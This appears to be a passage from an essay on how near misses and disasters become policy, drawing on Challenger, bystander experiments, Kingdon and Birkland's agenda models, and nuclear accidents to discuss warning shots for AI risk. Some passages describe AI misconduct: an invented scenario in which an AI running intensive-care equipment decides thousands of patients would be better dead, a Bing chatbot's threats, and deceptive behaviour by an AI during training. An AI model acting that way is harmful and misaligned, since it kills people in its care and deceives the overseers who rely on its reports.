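The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened next the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for any erosion, so the engineers did not expect the first damaged ring. They investigated, judged that the ring could lose that much material and still seal, and accepted the damage as a known risk. Each safe return seemed to confirm this judgement, and slightly worse damage on a later flight was only a little beyond what they had already accepted. Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario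 or Fail To* quotes Vaughan's summary that behaviour repeated without catastrophe "becomes the social norm for the organization".

The managers followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risks, and Vaughan did not think they were knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. This makes her account more worrying than a story about reckless individuals, because replacing the managers would not have solved the problem.

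Officials spoke of a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint. NASA had the kind of data the engineer had in the example above, but reached a conclusion close to the manager's.

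Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which organisations could have learned, but it doesn't follow that most near misses lead to disasters. If a large organisation records 1,000 near misses for each disaster, every disaster may have had obvious forerunners, but an official who stopped work after every near miss would get little done. The O-rings stand out in hindsight, but engineers had also reviewed and accepted a long list of other shuttle faults. The reports that deserve most attention are probably those of damage where the design allows for none, or those in which the accepted limit keeps moving.

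Even at NASA, which had lost two shuttles, whether people classed an event as a near miss depended partly on what their superiors seemed to care about. Peter Madsen, who studies organisations at Brigham Young University, examined how the agency recognises near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that recognition rose when leaders emphasised the significance of the project, and when they emphasised safety relative to other goals such as efficiency.

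### Waiting for other people to react

People also judge danger by how others react. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

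If each of three students independently had a 0.75 probability of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent, of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Eight is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The usual account is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw two people who looked calm.

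Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay on fire alarms around this experiment. He argued that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but that it gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish by going. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. People would always be able to dispute the signs, and they would still be waiting for permission to worry when AGI arrived.

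Yudkowsky's main evidence is that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky also described a conference at which leading AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years and, after a silence, got two hesitant answers.

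Another reason achievements are ambiguous is that the impressive tasks computers master first tend to be easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong on timing. He chose the examples of Wright and Fermi with hindsight, but he needs only the claim that experts' confidence is a poor guide to when a breakthrough will come. His argument is weaker against warning shots in general, because an accident can reveal a danger even if nobody agrees on when AGI will arrive. When he says there will never be an alarm, he also assumes that an alarm must come from the evidence itself. One reader of the essay pointed out that people leave a building when the bell rings partly because schools have drilled them to do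 it since childhood.

Asteroid astronomers issue a formal notification when the chance of an impact reaches 1 per cent, even though 99 out of 100 such asteroids should miss. Everyone involved agreed on this threshold beforehand, so an astronomer who reports that an asteroid has reached it doesn't risk looking hysterical. AI developers and governments could also agree in advance that certain test results or incidents will trigger a pause or an investigation. They would have nothing like an orbit to calculate, so their triggers would be more arbitrary, but they could still choose them.

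People's response to an agreed signal also depends on what others do. In one small experiment with a mock fire alarm, 22 participants each sat with a researcher who was posing as another participant. They were much less likely to leave if the researcher stayed seated. A government that reached an agreed threshold and saw its rivals carry on as usual would be in a similar position.

### What people need to know beforehand

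Gwern describes the same difficulty for a single observer when he remarks that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. He compared the Bing chatbot's threats to those of small children. Parents can laugh at a toddler who threatens them because they know that nearly all toddlers grow into decent adults. Without that knowledge, the same words would be alarming. In Bayesian terms, people get the likelihood ratio from what they already believe about children or chatbots, not from the observation itself.

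Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, concludes that most of the work has to happen before the event. In her model, a warning shot works under three conditions:

1. It provides information that the person already knows would confirm that AI is dangerous and requires urgent action.
2. The person can recognise this quickly.
3. It indicates an appropriate next action.

She illustrates what happens otherwise by imagining a disaster in which an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. One victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, many people have settled on an earlier explanation or lost interest. Others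 debate whether doctors should have kept the patients alive. The next such event causes less alarm because people feel they have heard it before.

The example is invented, but each part of it is plausible. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute years after the pandemic began. Elmore also gives real cases. In one, she writes, people working on AI safety had agreed that deceptive behaviour by an AI system during training would be a reason to stop everything. When an experiment at Anthropic produced something of the kind, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant. "Agreed" may be too strong a word for an informal expectation, but the episode suggests that a loosely worded threshold fails when people need it.

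A reader of her essay objected that a warning must also surprise people, who may learn nothing from an event that makes too much sense and may refuse to believe one that is too shocking. This seems to conflict with the demand that people be prepared, but the conflict mostly disappears once we separate their beliefs about how likely the danger is from their beliefs about what would count as evidence of it. Suppose an event is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous should move to 43 per cent, while someone who starts at 95 moves only to 98, and someone who starts at 1 moves only to 3. The people most open to a warning are therefore those who are undecided about the danger and already know what evidence would change their minds.

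Elmore's own conversion fits this description. She had studied enough linguistics to have a view on how hard it would be for a machine to use language, and ChatGPT surprised her by doing it. She left her job and founded PauseAI US within months.

The near-miss experiments suggest that she overstates how much preparation people need. A few sentences about how close a storm came to causing harm changed participants' decisions, without years of education. But those participants heard one account from one source. After a real incident, the company, its critics and its lawyers would each offer their own, and people with no framework for judging them might accept whichever came first. That framework can still be quite simple. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Much of the public was frightened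 anyway, because people could easily see that a rocket able to lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead.

Elmore's three conditions explain when a warning persuades people, but a vivid, misleading incident could satisfy all of them. Her third condition also favours campaigners with a simple demand ready, such as a pause, over investigators who don't yet know what went wrong.

### Whether false alarms reduce later responses

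Sandman observes that until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms. If so, publicising more of them could make people ignore later warnings.

The evidence is mixed. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, and later that year they had to decide whether to leave again as Hurricane Fran approached. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied their decisions in 1998. Dillon reports that they found no "cry wolf" effect, and that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in what people did about Fran. But in 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

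The hazards may explain part of the difference. Residents of South Carolina could watch Bertha come ashore in the next state and see that the warning had been reasonable. A tornado warning gives people only minutes to act, and when no tornado appears they may never learn how close one came. The number of false alarms matters too, because an effect too small to notice after one false alarm can add up over many. If each false alarm permanently reduced the share of people who respond by 1 per cent, the response to a real event after 99 false alarms would be 37 per cent of its original level.

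That is a reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence. For an asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, astronomers take more measurements and officials pay attention, but nobody evacuates. If the asteroid then misses, most people have lost nothing because of the alarm and have little reason to resent the next one.

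## How an incident becomes policy

People who recognise a warning still need a government to act on it, and every government has more problems than it can attend to. Political scientists use "agenda" for the short list of subjects that officials are seriously considering at a given time. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of how problems get onto the agenda and why only some of them lead to laws.

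### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described policy-making as three streams that run largely independently of one another (summarised in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from indicators such as accident statistics, from feedback on existing programmes, and from focusing events. Kingdon thought that figures and reports often fail to move anybody, and that a problem needs "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policy-maker's own experience.

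The policy stream contains proposed solutions, which civil servants, academics and campaigners may work on for years before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and what officials believe the public mood is.

A policy window opens when the three streams come together. Kingdon called the advocates who join the streams "policy entrepreneurs." They rarely create the window themselves, but they keep a proposal ready and present it as the answer when an event makes the public demand action.

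The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how an incident can become policy. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued for years about who should pay for such spills and already had bills to choose from, but none had enough support. The spill made further delay hard to defend, and the Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months later. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with ending the deadlock.

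If this account is right, people who start drafting a plan after an incident may finish it too late, and a proposal can be adopted because it is ready, even if it fits the problem badly. Planetary defence benefited because astronomers had already designed a survey when a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

The weakness of Kingdon's model is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a law passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a solution and a favourable mood, and if it failed, the analyst can name whichever was missing. Testing the model requires measuring these three parts separately from the result.

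### What makes an event focal

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, turned Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event into something researchers could measure. Under his 1997 definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must cause harm, or suggest future harm, that is concentrated in a particular place or community. Policy-makers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

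The condition about timing affects who gets to explain the event. A company that discovers a fault privately can prepare its account before anyone else hears of it. When a tanker runs aground, its owner and its critics have to start explaining at the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the issue. People blamed the *Exxon Valdez* spill on an act of God, a drunk captain or government interference. Those who blame the captain will want stricter rules for crews, while those who blame an act of God may see nothing to reform.

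Birkland measured attention through testimony to Congress and stories in the press. In his model, attention depends on media coverage, the damage and deaths, how widely the effects are felt, how many groups speak up, and their attitudes towards existing policy.

DeLeo and colleagues used a similar method for epidemics. For each quarter from 1995 to 2020, they counted stories in the New York Times and entries in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say in Congress. About eight additional human cases of avian influenza were associated with roughly a third more entries in the Record, and about 1.7 million additional cases of COVID-19 with an increase of at least 70 per cent. Eight cases of bird flu mattered to Congress because of what the virus might become, so politicians sometimes discuss a danger much larger than the current event. We can't tell from these figures how much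 of that discussion the cases caused, because scientists and officials were also warning about a pandemic.

### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most informative because both can devastate a city, yet they have had very different effects on American law. In his lecture slides *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005), he matches major earthquakes to later measures, most of them in California. The table gives a selection.

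| Earthquake | Measures that followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Safer school buildings (1933) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault-zone rules (1972), hospital safety (1973), a Seismic Safety Commission (1975) |
| Mexico City, 1985 | A Californian earthquake hazards law and a law on essential public buildings (both 1986) |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bonds to strengthen public buildings (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | A programme to strengthen or replace hospitals (1994) |

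Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy, Andrew, which struck south of Miami in 1992. Florida then changed its building code and set up a catastrophe fund for insurance losses.

He attributes much of the difference to who was ready to use the event. A large community of seismologists and structural engineers wanted a national earthquake programme and knew what it should contain. With allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston of California, they secured the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. The professional community for hurricanes was smaller, and Congress did not create a comparable programme for windstorms until 2004. At congressional hearings, witnesses on earthquakes talked about the national programme even when no particular earthquake was under discussion, while witnesses on hurricanes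 talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not a storm had just struck.

Newspaper coverage of hurricanes and earthquakes differed in a similar way. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland analysed New York Times stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 hurricane stories were about something other than an actual storm, while 210 of the 345 earthquake stories were about something other than an actual earthquake. Many of those 210 discussed larger earthquakes still to come, which kept the danger in the news between disasters.

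But Birkland lists several other differences between the two hazards. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane but not an earthquake, which makes earthquakes more frightening and gives people more reason to strengthen buildings in advance. Large earthquakes have repeatedly struck one state, while the worst hurricanes have been scattered. Reducing earthquake damage depends mostly on engineering, whereas reducing hurricane damage often means restricting where people can build. A comparison of four hazards can't separate the effects of all these differences.

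The history of Californian earthquakes is better evidence for the importance of advocates, because the hazard stayed roughly constant. Local boosters denied the danger after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and again after the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925, although Santa Barbara officials recognised that building codes had to take earthquakes into account. Seismologists had founded their society only in 1906, and structural engineering matured as a discipline between the 1930s and the 1960s. By 1985 California had enough expertise to pass laws after an earthquake in another country. Damage still mattered, and Birkland notes that denial was harder in 1933 because the destruction was in the Los Angeles area, where everyone could see it.

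Environmental groups pressed for action on oil spills, and they could mobilise people who had no professional interest in tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, they had pictures of oiled birds and beaches to show. The oil industry was organised too, but it had to defend itself while the clean-up was still in the news.

Nuclear power had strong organisations on both sides, so an accident could simply prolong an old argument. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American opponents of nuclear power saw their fears confirmed, while supporters could point out that the containment building had held. DeLeo and colleagues describe a similar problem with school shootings, which attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws. On such divisive subjects, each side tries to crowd out the other's account. Organised advocates therefore help mainly when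 equally determined opponents can't block them. Regulators can sometimes act without waiting for Congress, as they did after Three Mile Island.

### Long pauses and sudden changes

In the early 1990s the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a pattern in many areas of policy, which hardly change for long periods and then change sharply. They called it "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology, where it describes the same pattern in species.

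In their explanation, a legislature can debate only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to specialised committees and agencies, which work closely with the industries concerned. These specialists usually share a view of the subject and make small changes to policy. When the subject gets more attention, outsiders become involved, and the attention tends to be critical. People who saw the industry as a sign of progress may come to see it as a danger, and the specialists lose control of the policy.

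A simple model shows why policy would respond to incidents in rare, large steps. Suppose each incident adds one unit of pressure for reform, and opponents can block any reform until the pressure reaches ten units. The first nine incidents lead to no reform, and the tenth brings a major law. Journalists will probably credit the tenth incident with the law, and a researcher who counts responses will conclude that incidents work one time in ten, even though all ten contributed equally.

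Pressure can also fade between incidents. If a share r of it survives from each incident to the next, the pressure after n incidents is

(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The accumulated pressure can never exceed 1 / (1 − r), where r is the share that survives from one incident to the next. If half survives, the ceiling is two, which is too low to bring reform however many incidents occur. If 95 per cent survives, the fourteenth incident brings reform. An organised community can raise r by maintaining records, proposals and political contacts, as seismologists did. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that policy windows tend to open through accumulated experience rather than single events, which fits the model.

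The same uneven record could also arise by luck, if each incident had an independent one-in-ten chance of leading to reform. Researchers could distinguish luck from building pressure by checking whether reform becomes more likely as incidents add up. An ignored warning shot may still help bring about later reform, but only if pressure builds from one incident to the next.

### A test across 85 countries

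Most research on disasters and policy uses case studies, and researchers may be drawn to disasters that led to famous laws. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) instead compared 85 countries, whether or not their disasters had led to policy changes, in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*.

The researchers measured policy with scores from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a plan for reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2005. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). For each country, the researchers subtracted the average score for 2007–2011 from the average for 2011–2015.

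They then compared this change with the disasters of 2007–2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that is routine in one country may be rare in another. The disaster database held 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, most of which were used only to calculate those averages.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress and a fifth reported decline. The relationship between these changes and disasters was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. It stayed weak when the researchers used averages over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, and when they accounted for income, starting scores and types of hazard. Swaziland, now Eswatini, reported the largest improvement, 1.55 points, although disasters had affected fewer people there than usual. Chile and Japan both suffered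 economic losses several times their averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, but Japan's did not change, even though the period included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

This is good evidence against the idea that disasters in general push governments to prepare. It is much weaker evidence about exceptional disasters, which are what most people mean by warning shots, because the database included events that killed only ten people or affected only a hundred, and a country counted as heavily exposed once its figures rose above its own average.

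The study could easily have missed a strong effect of rare events. Suppose 40 countries had above-average disasters and 40 did not, and that two of the heavily exposed countries suffered an exceptional disaster that raised their scores by one point. The average for the exposed group would rise by only 2/40, or 0.05 points. If countries' changes have a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the study's figure for middle-income countries, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.10. That is twice the size of the rise, so the study would be unlikely to detect it.

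The timing could also hide quick reforms. If a government suffered a disaster in 2007 and raised its score from 2 to 4 before its first report, the study would record no change, whereas it would record a two-point gain if the same reform took until 2012. The scores are also subjective. After a disaster, officials may realize that their preparations were worse than they thought, so they could lower their scores even while those preparations were improving. The researchers compared the scores of the two biggest improvers with other published accounts, but no outside body verified the scores for all 85 countries.

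The measure doesn't cover some responses. Japan's disaster score stayed the same after Fukushima, even though the country drastically changed its energy policy by closing its nuclear reactors and restarting them only slowly. Nohrstedt and colleagues themselves point to regional responses that a national score may not capture, such as European flood policy after the 2002 floods and the Indian Ocean warning system built after the 2004 tsunami.

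Later research qualifies this result. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that economic losses did lead cities to do more, both about the kind of disaster they had just had and about general preparedness, but only in countries with greater capacity to adapt. More frequent disasters reduced action on other kinds of hazard. A city that keeps flooding may therefore do less about heatwaves, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes one kind of incident will prompt preparation for another.

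The two studies are compatible, since national governments may leave policy unchanged while cities act. But neither explains why similar disasters have such different effects. *Revisiting the role of disasters in climate policy-making*, a review of the research, concludes that recent work has made few advances on that question. Organised advocates, which Birkland emphasises, are a plausible explanation, but the 85-country study did not measure advocacy and so can't confirm it.

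### Attention, law and capacity

Researchers can disagree about whether an event "worked" because they are measuring different responses. Three levels of response are easy to confuse.

| Level | What changes | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda change | What officials and the public discuss | Hearings, speeches, news stories |
| Formal policy change | What the rules require or permit | Laws, regulations, budgets, official orders |
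| Working capacity | What people can do when the danger arrives | Inspections, trained staff, exercises, losses in the next comparable event |

A warning shot is supposed to produce working capacity, meaning readiness in practice, but this is the hardest level to measure. Deaths in the next disaster can serve as a test only if its size is taken into account, because a smaller flood kills fewer people even in a badly prepared country. Nohrstedt, Mondino and colleagues therefore controlled for flood size in *Assessing the myth of disaster risk reduction in the wake of catastrophic floods* (2024), which examined whether mortality fell after the deadliest floods in 23 flood-prone countries. Some earlier studies had found that fatal disasters improved protection, especially when they exposed flaws in existing policy, while others had found little or no effect.

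A government can pass many laws in response to an event and barely improve its capacity to handle the next one. Between March and August 2020, the United States enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19, one of which authorised $2 trillion in spending. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the immediate emergency and did not try to change institutions to prevent another one. That was a reasonable priority during a pandemic, but the laws should not be counted as preparation for the next.

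In American policy on natural disasters, law and practice diverged for years. The Stafford Act of 1988 offered states money for mitigation, which is work that reduces the damage from future disasters, but only after a disaster had struck. States had to write mitigation plans, but these often had little connection with the projects they carried out. From 1988 to mid-1996, mitigation spending under the act was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. In 2000 Congress added a programme for mitigation before disasters, but Birkland judged a few years later that officials' behaviour had not changed. Politicians gained more from handing out relief quickly than from spending the same money on the worst hazards in advance, although one study he cites found that each dollar spent on mitigation yielded four dollars in benefits.

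Capacity can also grow without a law to protect it. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which brought local governments and businesses together to reduce local risks. An assessment in 2000 found that communities were doing more, particularly those that had done little before. The Bush administration called the project ineffective and ended it in 2001. Birkland thinks it was easy to cancel partly because the agency's director had created it without a mandate from Congress, and few local supporters fought to keep it.

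## Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

One country's laws can't contain a danger that crosses borders, so governments have to agree on what to do. Their responses to four events differed widely. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant transformed regulation in the United States but led to no treaty. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to two treaties within five months. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but governments responded with a voluntary action plan. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

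Some writers on AI governance explain these differences by five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

1. An institution already exists that has technical expertise and can bring governments together.
2. The cause of the event is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The governments' political interests are aligned.
5. A solution is ready for them to adopt.

### Three Mile Island

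The Three Mile Island accident followed an earlier warning at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The fuel survived because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same sequence at full power could uncover the core, but neither the manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told other operators how to respond.

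On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the reactor was close to full power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Twelve days earlier, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and an attempt to cover it up.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In the *Attitudes and Practices* chapter of its report, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Witnesses repeatedly used the word "mindset" to describe what had gone wrong. After years of operation without a known injury to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough had become a conviction.

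The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* was equally critical of the regulator, the NRC, which it found so preoccupied with licensing plants that it did not put overall safety first. The NRC labelled a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then license each plant without resolving it, so a fault could escape attention because it was widespread.

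The NRC then changed operator training, emergency planning and control room design. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It also damaged the industry, though perhaps less than people remember. The NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, but Hans Blix, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the 1980s, thought that recession and weak demand for electricity had slowed the growth of nuclear power more than the accident had.

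American utilities also set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. The industry history *Our History* describes this as a response to the Kemeny recommendations, although the utilities had begun planning it before the commission reported. INPO sets standards, sends experienced people from other companies to examine each plant, and compares the plants' performance. The utilities had a selfish reason to pay for this, since an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO also collects reports of faults and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done properly after Davis-Besse.

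France and the Netherlands sent observers, and regulators in many countries revised their training and emergency plans. The accident had harmed nobody outside the United States, but the American government wanted a treaty. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how American officials tried from 1981 to 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on emergency help after a nuclear accident. Many governments thought a convention would intrude on matters within their own jurisdiction and preferred voluntary guidelines. The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985.

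The IAEA also took on new work because of Three Mile Island. In 1982 it created a programme of Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of foreign experts who spend about three weeks examining a plant at the host government's invitation. The first team went to South Korea in 1983, and that year the IAEA also opened an international system for reporting incidents. It had wanted such a system for years but, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, had met resistance, apparently because reports could embarrass a manufacturer or operator.

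These measures were voluntary, and governments made limited use of some of them. By 1986 the IAEA had published 60 codes and guides on nuclear plant safety. When it surveyed 62 member states in 1983, only nine of those that replied had officially endorsed these standards or made them a regulatory requirement. Three of the nine, Portugal, Thailand and Turkey, had no nuclear power plants.

### Chernobyl

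The Soviet Union had its own early warnings. Accidents at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 revealed serious weaknesses in the design, and in 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that the control rods were faulty. Fischer writes that the authorities knew of the defects and did little or nothing about them. He also finds no sign that they tried to apply the lessons of Three Mile Island. He suggests this may be because, in a command economy, foreign experience could change practice only if those in command understood it and acted on it.

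On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power safety equipment until the diesel generators started. They withdrew most of the control rods and switched off some safety systems. When the power surged, they tried to shut the reactor down by inserting the rods, which probably made the surge worse because of the reactor's faulty design. Two explosions destroyed the reactor. The Soviet government did not admit that there had been an accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April.

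The diplomatic response was fast. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two conventions, one requiring states to give early notice of an accident and one on assistance. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer calls this a speed record for an agreement between governments.

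The drafters could work quickly because they had the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 to build on and met at an agency to which both the Soviet Union and the Western countries already belonged. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the notification convention also needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it received on the day it opened for signature. It took effect thirty days later.

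The negotiators also left out what they could not agree on. The hardest question was whether states should have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Until the day before the drafting meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. The chairman's compromise was a new article under which states "may notify" others of accidents the convention does not otherwise cover. The five states that then openly possessed nuclear weapons later declared they would do so voluntarily.

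Italy's expert objected to a different weakness. A state has to give notice only if a release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another country, and the state where the accident happened makes that judgement first. France shared his concern that this could allow another delay like the one after Chernobyl. American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data. An episode in 2017 suggests that the concern was reasonable. Monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had occurred there. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if one of its plants was responsible.

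Even if the convention had existed in April 1986, it is doubtful that the Soviet Union's neighbours would have received the information they needed, although Blix thought they probably would have. The Soviet government had ignored the IAEA's guidelines and kept the accident from its own citizens. A binding duty would have made silence more politically damaging, but officials who hoped to hide the accident altogether might not have expected to face that damage.

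### What governments refused after Chernobyl

Neither convention helps prevent accidents. Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards, checked by inspections. In November 1986 more than 170 experts from 48 countries met to consider, among other things, whether some of the IAEA's standards could become binding. The United States and other countries with large nuclear programmes objected that binding rules would infringe national sovereignty, cost a great deal and tend towards the weakest standards that every country would accept. Blix (1986), in *The post-Chernobyl outlook for nuclear power*, had already judged in June that obligatory inspections were unlikely, although he found the argument for some binding rules convincing.

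Governments had taken this position before anyone drafted the conventions. The leaders of seven Western countries had declared that nuclear power, properly managed, would keep supplying a growing share of the world's electricity, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had said much the same. They needed to reassure the public, and a duty to warn neighbours did that while requiring little of them. Italy's expert argued that international measures had to make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public. Mandatory inspections would also have reassured people, but they could have forced governments to close plants or pay for expensive changes. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) for the September session reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

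A treaty on prevention, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came eight years later, in 1994. It requires its members to regulate their plants and to submit reports for other members to review. It has no inspectors and sets no detailed technical standards.

### From INPO to a worldwide association

Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere to copy what American utilities had done after Three Mile Island. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear operators, from 31 countries, came to sign its charter. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* quotes Lord Marshall, WANO's first chairman, telling them that it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, many of WANO's programmes followed the model of INPO, the body the American utilities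 had set up. WANO sends staff from one company's plants to review another's, and collects and circulates reports of faults.

INPO's example mattered because it answered practical objections. Ten years of American experience showed utilities in other countries that competitors would open their plants to one another and that the reviews did not ruin anyone. Demand also grew for the IAEA's review teams, which were also created after Three Mile Island. Fischer reports six missions in 1986 and 11 in 1989. By the end of 1995 the teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries, and many of the requests now came from industrialised countries, which had made few before Chernobyl.

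Much of the response to Chernobyl therefore built on work done after Three Mile Island. The American campaign for a convention failed in 1984, but the guidelines governments accepted instead became the basis of the 1986 treaties. A researcher who counted treaties in 1985 to measure the international effect of Three Mile Island would have found none, and missed the guidelines, the review teams and INPO.

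A drawback of peer review is that outsiders can't easily check it. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* explains that the visits depend on discretion and trust, because staff speak more openly to colleagues who will not publish what they hear. The arrangement can also survive serious political conflict. In July 2022, a few months after Russian troops had occupied the Chernobyl site, the plant stayed in WANO but received approval to move from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre, as Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) reports.

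### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*, written that spring, describes the French president Nicolas Sarkozy as pressing for deep changes to international safety rules. In September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency endorsed an action plan that asked governments to reassess their plants and invite more reviews but did not require either.

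Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older plants to move towards the same standard. The convention's members met in Vienna in February 2015 to decide on it. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and the meeting instead adopted a declaration with similar principles but no legal force. The European Union had already made a comparable objective binding on its members in 2014.

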